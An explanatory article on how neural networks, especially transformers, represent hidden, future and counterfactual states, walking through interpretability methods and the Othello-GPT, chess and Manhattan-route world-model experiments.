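# How AI systems represent hypothetical, future and unobserved states, and how those representations affect their decisions

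## What does it mean for an AI system to represent a state it cannot observe?

In artificial intelligence, a state is a description of a situation at one moment, such as which disc lies on each square of a board, or where a car is and how fast the traffic around it is moving. AI systems often have to work with states that their input does not show. A program that receives only a list of the moves in a game has to choose a legal next move without seeing the board. A driving system that loses sight of a cyclist behind a van still has to allow for the cyclist.

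Most of these systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through many steps of arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Training on examples sets the constants in that arithmetic, and no programmer decides what the intermediate lists represent. Researchers have to run an experiment to find out whether one of those lists encodes the hidden board, and a different experiment to find out whether the encoding affects the output. A network can encode information that its later steps never use, or use the information and still produce an output that depends mostly on something else. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the network represents a state, that it uses the representation, and that the representation determines what the system does.

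### Four kinds of state that the input lacks

The cyclist behind the van is part of the unobserved present, a state that holds now but is missing from the input. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) starts from the standard description of this situation in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward. The environment has a true state, and the system receives only an observation that depends on it. The system therefore needs a belief, a probability for each possible state of the environment, which it updates with every new observation. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) writes the inferred state as a draw from q(sₜ | hₜ), where the history hₜ contains all observations so far and all earlier actions. The current camera frame may show only the van, but the history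 includes earlier frames that showed the cyclist riding towards it.

A future state is how things will be later. It depends partly on events outside the system's control and partly on what the system does next.

A hypothetical state is one that someone supposes in order to answer a question, whether or not it is true. A doctor may ask what symptoms a patient would have after swallowing arsenic, find that they match the patient's actual symptoms, and conclude that the patient did swallow it. Philosophers often call such suppositions "counterfactual" too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) applies the word to conditionals of the form "if it had been so, this would have followed", and notes that the if-clause may turn out to be true.

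In the narrower sense that matters for the study of AI systems, a counterfactual state is the state that would have resulted in one particular past case if something in it had been different. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, uses an old pair of sentences to show how this differs from adding a supposition to the known facts. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true because we know Kennedy was killed, so if Oswald is innocent, there must be another killer. Few people accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." To judge that sentence, one has to go back to before the shooting, suppose that Oswald doesn't shoot, and leave open whether Kennedy dies. Both sentences suppose that Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, but only the first keeps Kennedy's death fixed.

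The four kinds overlap. A chess position three moves ahead is in the future, and it is also hypothetical while the opponent may still play something else. The kinds differ most in how you could check them. You can walk round the van to see what is behind it, or wait to see what the future brings, but no recording shows what would have happened after a different action, since each episode happens only once. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) therefore used a driving simulator in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, because it can replay the same scene with one action changed.

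### How a language model computes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and nearly all use a design called the transformer. The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Each layer reads the activation and adds its own result to it, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream.

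The attention mechanism in each layer lets a position use information from the residual streams of earlier positions, but not later ones. After the last layer, the unembedding step converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary and then into probabilities. The model outputs one token, appends it to the input and runs again. The same design works when the tokens are moves in a game or turns on a route. In all these cases, the basic training task is to predict the next token, and it doesn't explicitly include a board or a map.

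### Reading activations

The most direct way to look for a state in an activation is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as the colour of one square, from the activation. The researcher runs the network on many inputs for which the true state is known, collects the activations and trains the probe on them. A linear probe can only multiply each number in the activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. If it predicts the colour well on new inputs, a weighted sum can extract the colour from the activation. This does not show whether any later layer extracts it.

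The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding step, which normally runs only after the last layer, to an activation from a middle layer to show which tokens the activation is closest to. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held for philosophy students, one participant gave a model the pairs man and woman, king and queen, actor and actress, and then the word "pilot" with its partner missing. Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top token was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The readout shows what is present at a layer, but later layers may overwrite it, and the model may rely on information that never appears among the top tokens. The method works poorly for the arrangement of a whole board, because no single token names it.

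The lens also fails outright on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports implausible readouts for BLOOM and GPT Neo, two families of open models, and cautions that different layers may represent the same feature in different ways. Its remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. But the correction is trained to match the model's final output, so the tuned lens is better at showing what the model is likely to predict than what it is computing along the way, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. A newer relative, the J-lens, uses the average effect of changes at a given layer on the final layer, which researchers estimate once on web text. *MicroLens* (2026) compares the three lenses.

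### Changing activations

Probes and lenses only read a network's activations. To learn whether the network uses the information found this way, a researcher has to intervene by changing an activation during a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

Ablation, the bluntest intervention, overwrites a component's output with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, to see what stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* why the results are hard to interpret. While a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations carry the language of the sentence, the landmark, and the fact that the sentence concerns a location. Setting them to zero may destroy all of this information at once. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because some networks have backup components that take over when the usual one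 fails. In one case they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a different input. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts to "Paris", that activation was sufficient, in this context, to carry the difference between the two landmarks; if it stays "Rome", the difference lay elsewhere.

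Copying a component's activation from a clean run into a run on a corrupted prompt tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the output, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Suppose an output requires both component A and component B. Copying A's clean activation into the corrupted run does not restore the output, because B is still corrupted, but copying A's corrupted activation into the clean run breaks it. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one recovers the output, and corrupting only one leaves it intact. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that any patching result holds only for the kind of prompts the researcher used.

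Most patching experiments change one component at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) prove in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that, for idealised connections, this can miss interactions between components. For example, a component that adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer may add more or less once an earlier component has changed, and single patches generally cannot reveal this. How much this matters in a trained network has to be measured. The interaction was very small in their exploratory test on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, where changing the earlier component altered the later one's effect by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

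In steering, the researcher adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, typically the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work controlled honesty and refusal this way without retraining, but later work found the effect unreliable. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering works best when the individual activation differences point in a common direction. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a representation, since the model may have one that no single direction captures.

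Researchers can also use training to find the directions, an approach called distributed alignment search. It begins with a hypothesis about what the network computes. For example, a competent model completes the text "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave the milk to" with "Mary". The hypothesis might be that the model stores the recipient's name as a separate item somewhere in the middle layers. The search rotates the activation into new coordinates, swaps a few of those coordinates between two runs, rotates back and lets the run continue. Training adjusts the rotation, while the network's parameters stay fixed, until the swap changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes the aim as finding a subspace that causally carries the concept. The usual score is the share of cases in which the swap produces the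 predicted answer.

A high score is informative only if the map from activations to concepts is simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a map of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm. On the task with John, Mary and the milk, the paper's maps scored 100% even with language models that still had their random starting weights. Those models could not do the task at all, so the score came from computation in the maps.

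Even with a simple map, interventions in general may produce activations that the network never produces by itself. Suppose that all natural activations lie within a disc of radius r, and that two of them sit on its edge at (r, 0) and (0, r). Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found such departures in practice for several methods, including learned subspaces. Many are harmless because later layers ignore the difference. Others can produce the output change that the hypothesis predicted by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal operation.

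### What counts as a world model

Researchers often call an internal representation of a world's states a world model, and they have argued for years about which networks have one. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) offer a definition that experiments can test. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner, for which the world W is the living room. A camera turns the state of the room into an image (this observation step is α), and the network f turns the image into motor commands.

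Now cut the network at some layer. Call the part before the cut f₁ and the part after it f₂, so that

f = f₂ ∘ f₁,

which means that f₁ runs first and f₂ works on its result. The activations at the cut contain a world model M, here the robot's place on a floor plan, if a simple function g recovers from them what a simple description φ says about the room itself:

φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

One way to get the robot's position is to measure it in the room. Another is to photograph the room, run the first half of the network on the photograph and apply g. The definition requires the two results to agree, at least to a good approximation. In experiments, g is usually a linear probe.

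The requirement that the functions be simple matters most. If g could be any function, it could calculate the position from whatever traces of the image remain in the activations, and we would learn little about the network from its success, a problem that Sutter and colleagues demonstrated. The description φ has to be simple too, although for a messy world "simple" may mean only that a person can make the judgement. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network from 2017 that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. Its makers found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. In this example, φ is a human reader's verdict on the review, and g selects that neuron's activation.

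A probe can succeed just because the state is easy to read from the input, so the definition has further conditions. One is that a world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function recovers it from the raw input. If the vacuum cleaner's camera hung from the ceiling and a weighted sum of pixels gave the robot's position, finding that position in a middle layer would not show that the network had worked anything out. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of some facts, such as which capital belongs to which country. Li and colleagues therefore hold that more work is needed before anyone can say that language models learned the geography that probes find in them. Similarly, a theorem of Floris Takens shows that, for a system with n variables, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct the shape of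 the whole system's motion. A network that receives a long run of such readings has the full state in its input from the start. One practical check is to fit the same kind of probe to a random function of the input and see whether it does as well.

For a world model to be emergent, there must also be no simple function that recovers it from the network's output. A network that must output a text's sentiment will contain that sentiment somewhere, so finding it there does not show that it is emergent.

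None of this connects the world model to the network's output. With enough numbers in an activation, some weighted sum is likely to match an aspect of the world that f₂ does not use. So Li and colleagues add a causal condition, in a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, called causal completeness, M alone determines the output, so some function φ₂ satisfies φ₂ ∘ g = f₂. They expect this only in small artificial tasks, such as addition on a clock face. In the weak form, M determines one aspect of the output. For example, holding the review network's sentiment neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and holding it at one made the network write positive text, but the neuron alone did not determine the next character. A simple g is evidence that a network represents a state, and meeting the weak causal condition is evidence that the network uses it.

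The causal test is difficult to apply in practice to a transformer. Li and colleagues compare the residual stream to scratch paper, on which several layers write parts of a world model and from which several layers read. A probe can read the residual stream at a single layer, but an edit at one layer and one position leaves the old version in place elsewhere. In a network trained on moves of the board game Othello, editing several layers worked better than editing one.

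The definition is deliberately based on a network's internal workings, regardless of how well the network performs. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences, but it would be odd to say that the table models the game. A world model also doesn't have to cover everything. Li and colleagues guess that the most anyone will find in a general-purpose language model is a local world model, one that works for a limited range of inputs.

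### States, and what actions do to them

Li and colleagues leave actions out. Their vacuum cleaner has a world model if it encodes where it is, even if nothing in it encodes where it would be after turning left. In reinforcement learning and robotics the term normally means something stronger. Zidan and colleagues define a world model as a system that approximates

p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ),

the probability of the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the present state and an action. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) separates the two ingredients by name: the state, and the dynamics that carry one state and an action into the next.

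A network can represent the world in either sense without doing so in the other. It may encode a board position perfectly but be unable to compute the position after a hypothetical move. Engineers may also train an entire network to predict the results of actions, and call it a world model, even though no simple function recovers the state of the world from its activations. The Shanghai team describe a practical form of this second case, in which a video generator can produce strikingly realistic futures but still be unreliable for control because it does not preserve hidden state. They prefer to treat understanding the present state as the primary goal and prediction as a means to that end, though the definitions don't settle which should take priority.

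### What would have happened

A model that can predict the effects of actions cannot necessarily answer counterfactual questions. For example, suppose a boat is commanded to move 2 m east and ends up 3 m east of where it started. A counterfactual question is where it would have ended up if the command had been to move 1 m west.

Suppose that the boat's final position is the command plus the drift from the current, with east as positive. Pearl gives a three-step procedure for working out what would have happened under a different command. The first step, abduction, is to infer the hidden circumstances from what happened. The boat was commanded to move 2 m east and ended up 3 m east, so the current carried it 1 m east. The second, action, is to change the command to −1 and keep everything else the same, including the current. The third, prediction, is to apply the rule again, which gives −1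 + 1 = 0, so the boat would have ended up where it started. When the evidence does not determine the hidden circumstances, abduction gives a range of possible currents with a probability for each, and prediction gives a range of final positions.

A forecaster who skipped the first step would get a different result. If currents in that water run east as often as west, and equally hard, the best guess for a command of 1 m west is a final position 1 m west, which is correct for boats in general but wrong for this boat on this occasion. Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a recorded drive in which a car approaches a junction and a red car then comes out of a side street. They ask what the camera would have filmed had the driver accelerated. The forecast p(Y | H, a′) uses only the new action a′ and the shared history H, which ends before the red car appears. The counterfactual p(Yₐ′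 | H, F⁺) also uses F⁺, the rest of the recording, in which the red car appears. They place the two on different rungs of Pearl's ladder: predicting from passive observation at the bottom, predicting the effect of an action in general above it, and saying what would have happened in one observed episode at the top.

The top rung also requires the most prior knowledge. We can carry the current over from the real trip to the imagined one only if we know that the current does not depend on the command. The introduction *What is a counterfactual* illustrates this with a game of dice, in which the answer depends on whether the changed game would have had the same roll or a new one. The form of the rule matters just as much, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that counterfactual answers depend strongly on such details. Suppose there was no current and the engine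 overshoots every command by half. That rule fits the observation equally well, since 1.5 × 2 = 3, so we cannot tell from one trip which rule is correct. But under the new rule, the boat would have ended up 1.5 m west on the imagined trip.

A neural network may also answer "0 m" correctly without working through these steps, if its training data contained a similar puzzle. To test this, a researcher could look for the inferred current in the activations, change it from 1 m to 2 m during the run, and check whether the answer moves from 0 m to 1 m east.

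## Does a model trained only on lists of moves track the board?

The board game Othello is a convenient test of whether a network tracks a hidden state, because a list of moves determines the board exactly without showing it. Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs, along a row, column or diagonal, between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can change several squares, and a disc may change colour many times in a game.

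### Learning from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Each token stands for one of the 60 squares where players can place a disc. The network received no board, no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours.

They trained one version on 20 million synthetic games, in which both sides made random legal moves, and another on four-fifths of about 140,000 games between human players, keeping the rest for testing. In the random games, the best prediction spreads the probability evenly over all legal moves. Training on these games therefore rewards a network for identifying which moves are legal, but not which are good.

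On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the version trained on human games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues tested whether the network had memorised games by training another copy without any game that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

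Looking only at the top prediction is a lenient test, however. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. The total stays low for most of the game but grows as the board fills, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the activations contain the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Some probes were linear, and others were small nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. The table gives the lowest error rate for each kind of probe across all layers. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

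| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on human games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Even the untrained network, whose weights are random, preserves some information about which moves occurred, so a probe on it can do better than guessing. Training the network on random games reduced the nonlinear probe's error rate from 25.4% to 1.7%. The linear probe improved only slightly, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board in a nonlinear form.

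Another possibility, raised in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that a nonlinear probe computed the board itself rather than reading it from the network. The untrained baseline shows that the probe could not do this from just any activations, but it may still have assembled the board from simpler pieces in the trained network's activations.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network, but labelled each disc by player instead of colour. The probes classified discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). They were right about 99% of the time from the middle layers onwards, with a peak accuracy of 99.6%. Linear probes for black and white reached only 75%.

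A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. Suppose that an activation contains m and t but not their product. A linear probe can then compute only a score of the form

am + bt + c.

The score has to be positive for black discs, where m and t are both 1 or both −1. Adding the scores for those two cases gives 2c, so c must be positive. The score has to be negative for white discs, where one of the two numbers is 1 and the other is −1. Those two scores also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions. A nonlinear probe can combine m and t in the required way, which would explain its success with black and white.

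Some of the board can be inferred from the moves without working out any flips, because most discs keep the colour they had when a player placed them. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on a summary of who placed each disc. They labelled squares as black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, so the linear probe's 74% accuracy with those labels is no evidence that the network had worked out the flips. When the labels were mine, yours and empty, the classifiers reached 81%, while a linear probe on the activations reached 99%. The activations must therefore contain the effects of flips in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

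### Changing one disc

The probes show that the network represents the board. To find out whether it also uses the board to predict moves, researchers edited it.

A game of Othello starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on d5 and e4. Black opens with d3, which traps the white disc on d4 between d3 and d5 and turns it black. White now has only the disc on e5 and three legal moves: c3, which traps d4; c5, which traps d5; and e3, which traps e4.

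Now suppose that a researcher sets d4 back to white inside the network, while the input still contains only the move d3. White is about to move, so the disc has to change from "yours" to "mine". If x is the activation and w is the direction that the probe uses for "mine" at d4, the edit is

x′ = x + αw,

where α sets its strength. The edit raises the probe's reading for "mine" at d4, while readings along directions at right angles to w stay the same. If later layers read the colour of d4 along a similar direction, they will now receive the edited colour.

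On the edited board, c3 is illegal because it no longer traps any discs. The white disc on d4 makes three new moves legal: d2 traps d3, d6 traps d5, and f4 traps e4. Moves c5 and e3 remain legal. If the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves, it should give c3 a lower probability than before and d2, d6 and f4 higher ones.

A change that matches this prediction is stronger evidence than an accurate probe, because the probe would be just as accurate if no later layer used the colour of d4. General damage to the activations is also an unlikely explanation. It might lower the probability of c3, but it probably wouldn't raise the probabilities of exactly the three squares predicted from the rules. The researcher obtained w from labelled boards, without using information about which moves should follow from an edit.

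The edited board in this example also cannot occur in a legal game. It has five discs, so only one move has taken place, and the first move always leaves four black discs and one white. The network therefore cannot have learned its new predictions from training games that reached this position.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the probing result to hearing an unseen caller name legal moves during your game, then finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that exactly matches your board. To extend the analogy, an edit is like moving one seed and checking whether the calls change.

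Li and colleagues ran such edits on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. Their probes were nonlinear, so they could not simply add a direction and instead adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe's output changed to the new colour. They also had to repeat the edit at several layers. In one case they traced, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's old colour, and the new colour held only after further edits.

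They scored each case by comparing the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The example above has five legal moves after the edit, so they would take the network's top five predictions. If these still included c3 and left out f4, that would count as two errors. Without an edit, the average was 2.68 errors on reachable boards and 2.59 on unreachable ones. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06.

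Nanda and colleagues added a direction at every layer, which worked about as well, reducing the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also found a direction for "this disc has just flipped", which would apply to d4 after Black's opening move. Subtracting it was less effective, reducing the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. The network therefore uses information about what the last move changed as well as about the resulting board.

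Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares mattered for a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it had learned something about how strong players choose among legal moves.

### Other networks and other rules

The basic result has been reproduced across several model designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, each model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Their internal features also matched closely once the researchers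 had aligned them. This match shows that different designs learn similar features, but it is less direct evidence that the models represent a board than experiments that edit those features.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) varied the rules of Othello and trained single networks on two versions of the game at once. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, and in another, trapped discs disappear. Probes trained on one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as probes trained on that other game.

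Researchers also trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a version with the same rules but scrambled square names. The probe directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After a single rotation of the activation space, the similarity rose to 0.98, whereas the same procedure gave only 0.68 for random directions. The network had learned the same arrangement of the board twice, once for each set of square names.

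But a network can encode the board without using it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT. Even a one-layer version predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the larger networks. But editing its activations along the probe's directions showed that the one-layer model did not use this information to choose moves.

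Whether edits work also depends on the game. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, kept the network's design and training fixed and changed only the rules. In ordinary Othello, a move flips 2.2 discs on average. In the first simplified game, players may place a disc anywhere next to one of their own, and the average falls to 0.27. The second has the same placement rule but no flips. The third keeps Othello's placement rule but has no flips, and a disc's colour depends only on its square.

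Probes read the board well in all these games, but every simplification made edits less effective. Edits worked much less well even in one variant whose legal moves still depend on the full board. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that a network learns a usable board when the need to predict accurately pushes it to compress the history of moves into a board. They caution that where edits fail, the network might still use the board in a form the probe misses.

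### Chess from game records

The Othello results were clearest for networks trained on random games. The network trained on human games made more illegal moves, and Nanda and colleagues had little success with their linear methods on it. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human data set was too small. Karvonen tested this in chess, which has far more recorded games, by training two transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The transformers read each game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character.

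The 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest setting. Memorised games cannot explain this, because every game in a random sample of 100 had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

Karvonen's linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which makes 13 possibilities. They were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. The labels had to identify pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. According to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), linear probes for white and black pieces failed in both chess and Othello.

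To edit the network's representation of the board, Karvonen picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square. The text of the game stayed the same. The edit raised the share of the larger network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Before the edit, the illegal moves were typically moves of the missing piece.

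After the edits, the network stopped moving the deleted piece and also made moves that were legal only because the piece was gone. For example, if a pawn disappears from c2, a queen on d3 can move there. Only 85.4% of the network's moves after the edits were legal on the original board. In one case, though, deleting a pawn had the side effect of making the probe's readings of the other pawns less distinct.

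The chess networks also represent the strength of the human players, which isn't visible on the board. An estimate of a player's strength helps to predict their next move. A linear probe could tell whether a player's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, was below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

Karvonen then took the average difference between activations in games by strong and weak players, and added it to the network's activations during play. In games from the normal starting position, this raised the larger network's win rate against Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting the difference lowered the win rate to 11.9%. Adding the difference had a much larger effect when games began with 20 random moves, raising the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. A possible explanation is that the random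 moves look like the work of weak players, so the network predicts more weak moves. Unlike a program trained to win, it predicts what the recorded players would do, and its estimate of their strength affects which moves it chooses.

A newer benchmark, *Chess-World-Model* (2026), uses 10 million chess games to compare how well different network designs can track the exact board. Because it trains the networks directly on that task, it doesn't test whether a model learns to track the board by predicting moves.

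### Many local rules or one procedure?

A person who replays an Othello game can use one procedure for every move: place the disc, look along all eight directions and turn over any of the opponent's discs it traps. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argue that Othello-GPT probably works differently. Their best guess is that it combines many independent rules, each of which covers a small part of the board and is often but not always right.

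One example is a neuron (a unit that computes one number) in an early layer. If the last move was a4 and there are discs on b4 and c4, the neuron pushes the represented colours of b4, c4 and d4 towards "yours". The rule does not carry over to similar lines elsewhere on the board. The neuron also fires in some positions where it gives the wrong colours, which later layers then have to correct. More generally, the represented colours shift back and forth through the early layers, as one would expect if the network were adding up many fallible rules.

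The later layers contain similar rules for legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, and neurons in three of these layers recognised about three quarters of the patterns almost perfectly. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the network may also have learned a general procedure they did not find.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. Short lists of if-then conditions described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. To test their effect, the researchers switched off the neurons that respond to a particular pattern. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made it legal. These neurons therefore affect the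 output, but the network usually has other ways to reach the same prediction. More than half the neurons in that layer did not fit a short rule, and the paper cites separate work on circuits that are not rule-based and carry colour changes from one move to the next.

One reply is that a transformer of this kind would need local rules in any case. A reader pointed out in the discussion of the 2024 analysis that Othello-GPT cannot replay a game one move at a time. If it completes each board at layer 5, the board from the previous move is also not complete until layer 5, which is too late to use in computing the current one. With eight layers and up to 60 moves, the network has to work out most of the board in parallel from partial results.

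Another reader compared the network to an electronic circuit that adds numbers. Each part performs only a simple logical operation, yet the whole circuit adds correctly. Similarly, a long list of local rules could be a general procedure that runs all at once, provided a short description generates the whole list. The a4 rule counts against this because it has no equivalent elsewhere on the board and doesn't check whose discs it turns over.

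A second reply is that a representation can be real however the network computes it. Chawla and colleagues use "world model" in the weaker of its two senses, to mean a representation of the hidden state. On this view, the local rules explain how Othello-GPT computes its representation of the board, but they do not undermine the evidence from the edits. The edits replace part of that representation after it has been computed and show that later layers use the replacement.

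The finished board also has more structure than a list of unrelated facts, even though the network builds it out of irregular local rules. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, started from an ordinary linear probe with 192 directions, one for each possible content of each of the 64 squares. They replaced these with one vector for each square, one for each possible content and a shared rule for combining the two. The new probe had little more than half as many parameters but was still 99% accurate. Edits based on it left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once.

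The objection matters because a collection of local rules, unlike a general procedure that works on any board, may fail on patterns that were rare in training. Lin and colleagues suggest that such failures might explain the few illegal moves that Othello-GPT still makes, but they did not test this.

Evidence also suggests that the network's predictions depend on more than the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which a probe reads the whole board correctly with the first layer at which the logit lens shows the right set of legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this becomes more common towards the end. Few squares are empty by then and most of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to find the legal moves without the complete board. Editing the board representation still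 changed the predictions as expected in these late positions, which suggests that the network uses the board alongside some simpler method.

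## Why can a model with an accurate internal map still make illegal moves?

A list of turns determines where a taxi is without showing it, just as a list of moves determines the board in Othello. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route gives an origin and a destination, then compass directions such as "N NW E", then a stop token. The networks learned to predict the next token and never received the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

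Vafa and colleagues trained one network on the shortest routes between real pickup and drop-off points, another on shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets. All three seemed to have learned the map, since their top prediction was a legal turn almost 100% of the time and linear probes identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. But the networks failed other tests so badly that the researchers concluded none had recovered the map. A later study found an accurate map in the random-walk network's activations.

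### Comparing what can happen next

A model's legal moves are weak evidence that it has an internal map of the game. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

A stricter test checks moves further ahead. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two different states of a system like this one, at least one sequence of moves is legal from one state and illegal from the other. That sequence may be many moves long. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea.

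The compression test compares two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so the same continuations are legal after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after one route, using only moves with a probability above 1%. The pair passes only if every move in those continuations also has a probability above 1% after the other route.

The distinction test compares routes that lead to different states. Some continuations are legal from one state but not the other, and recall is the share of these that the model accepts from the first state and rejects from the second. Precision is the share of continuations the model accepts from only one of the states that are in fact legal from only that state.

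In another test, the researchers forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's move with the legal move it ranked lowest, while keeping the destination reachable.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid rides, no detours | Valid rides, 10% detours | Valid rides, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
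| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

The random-walk model distinguished different states but treated half of the identical ones as different. This result depends on the 1% threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, the model's compression score rose to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11 because it also accepted many illegal continuations.

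On the same tests, the previous section's Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, and the one trained on human games scored 0.00. Large language models also did poorly. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about who sits in which of three seats when the clues fixed the answer, but scored only 0.21 on compression when different sets of clues left the same arrangements open.

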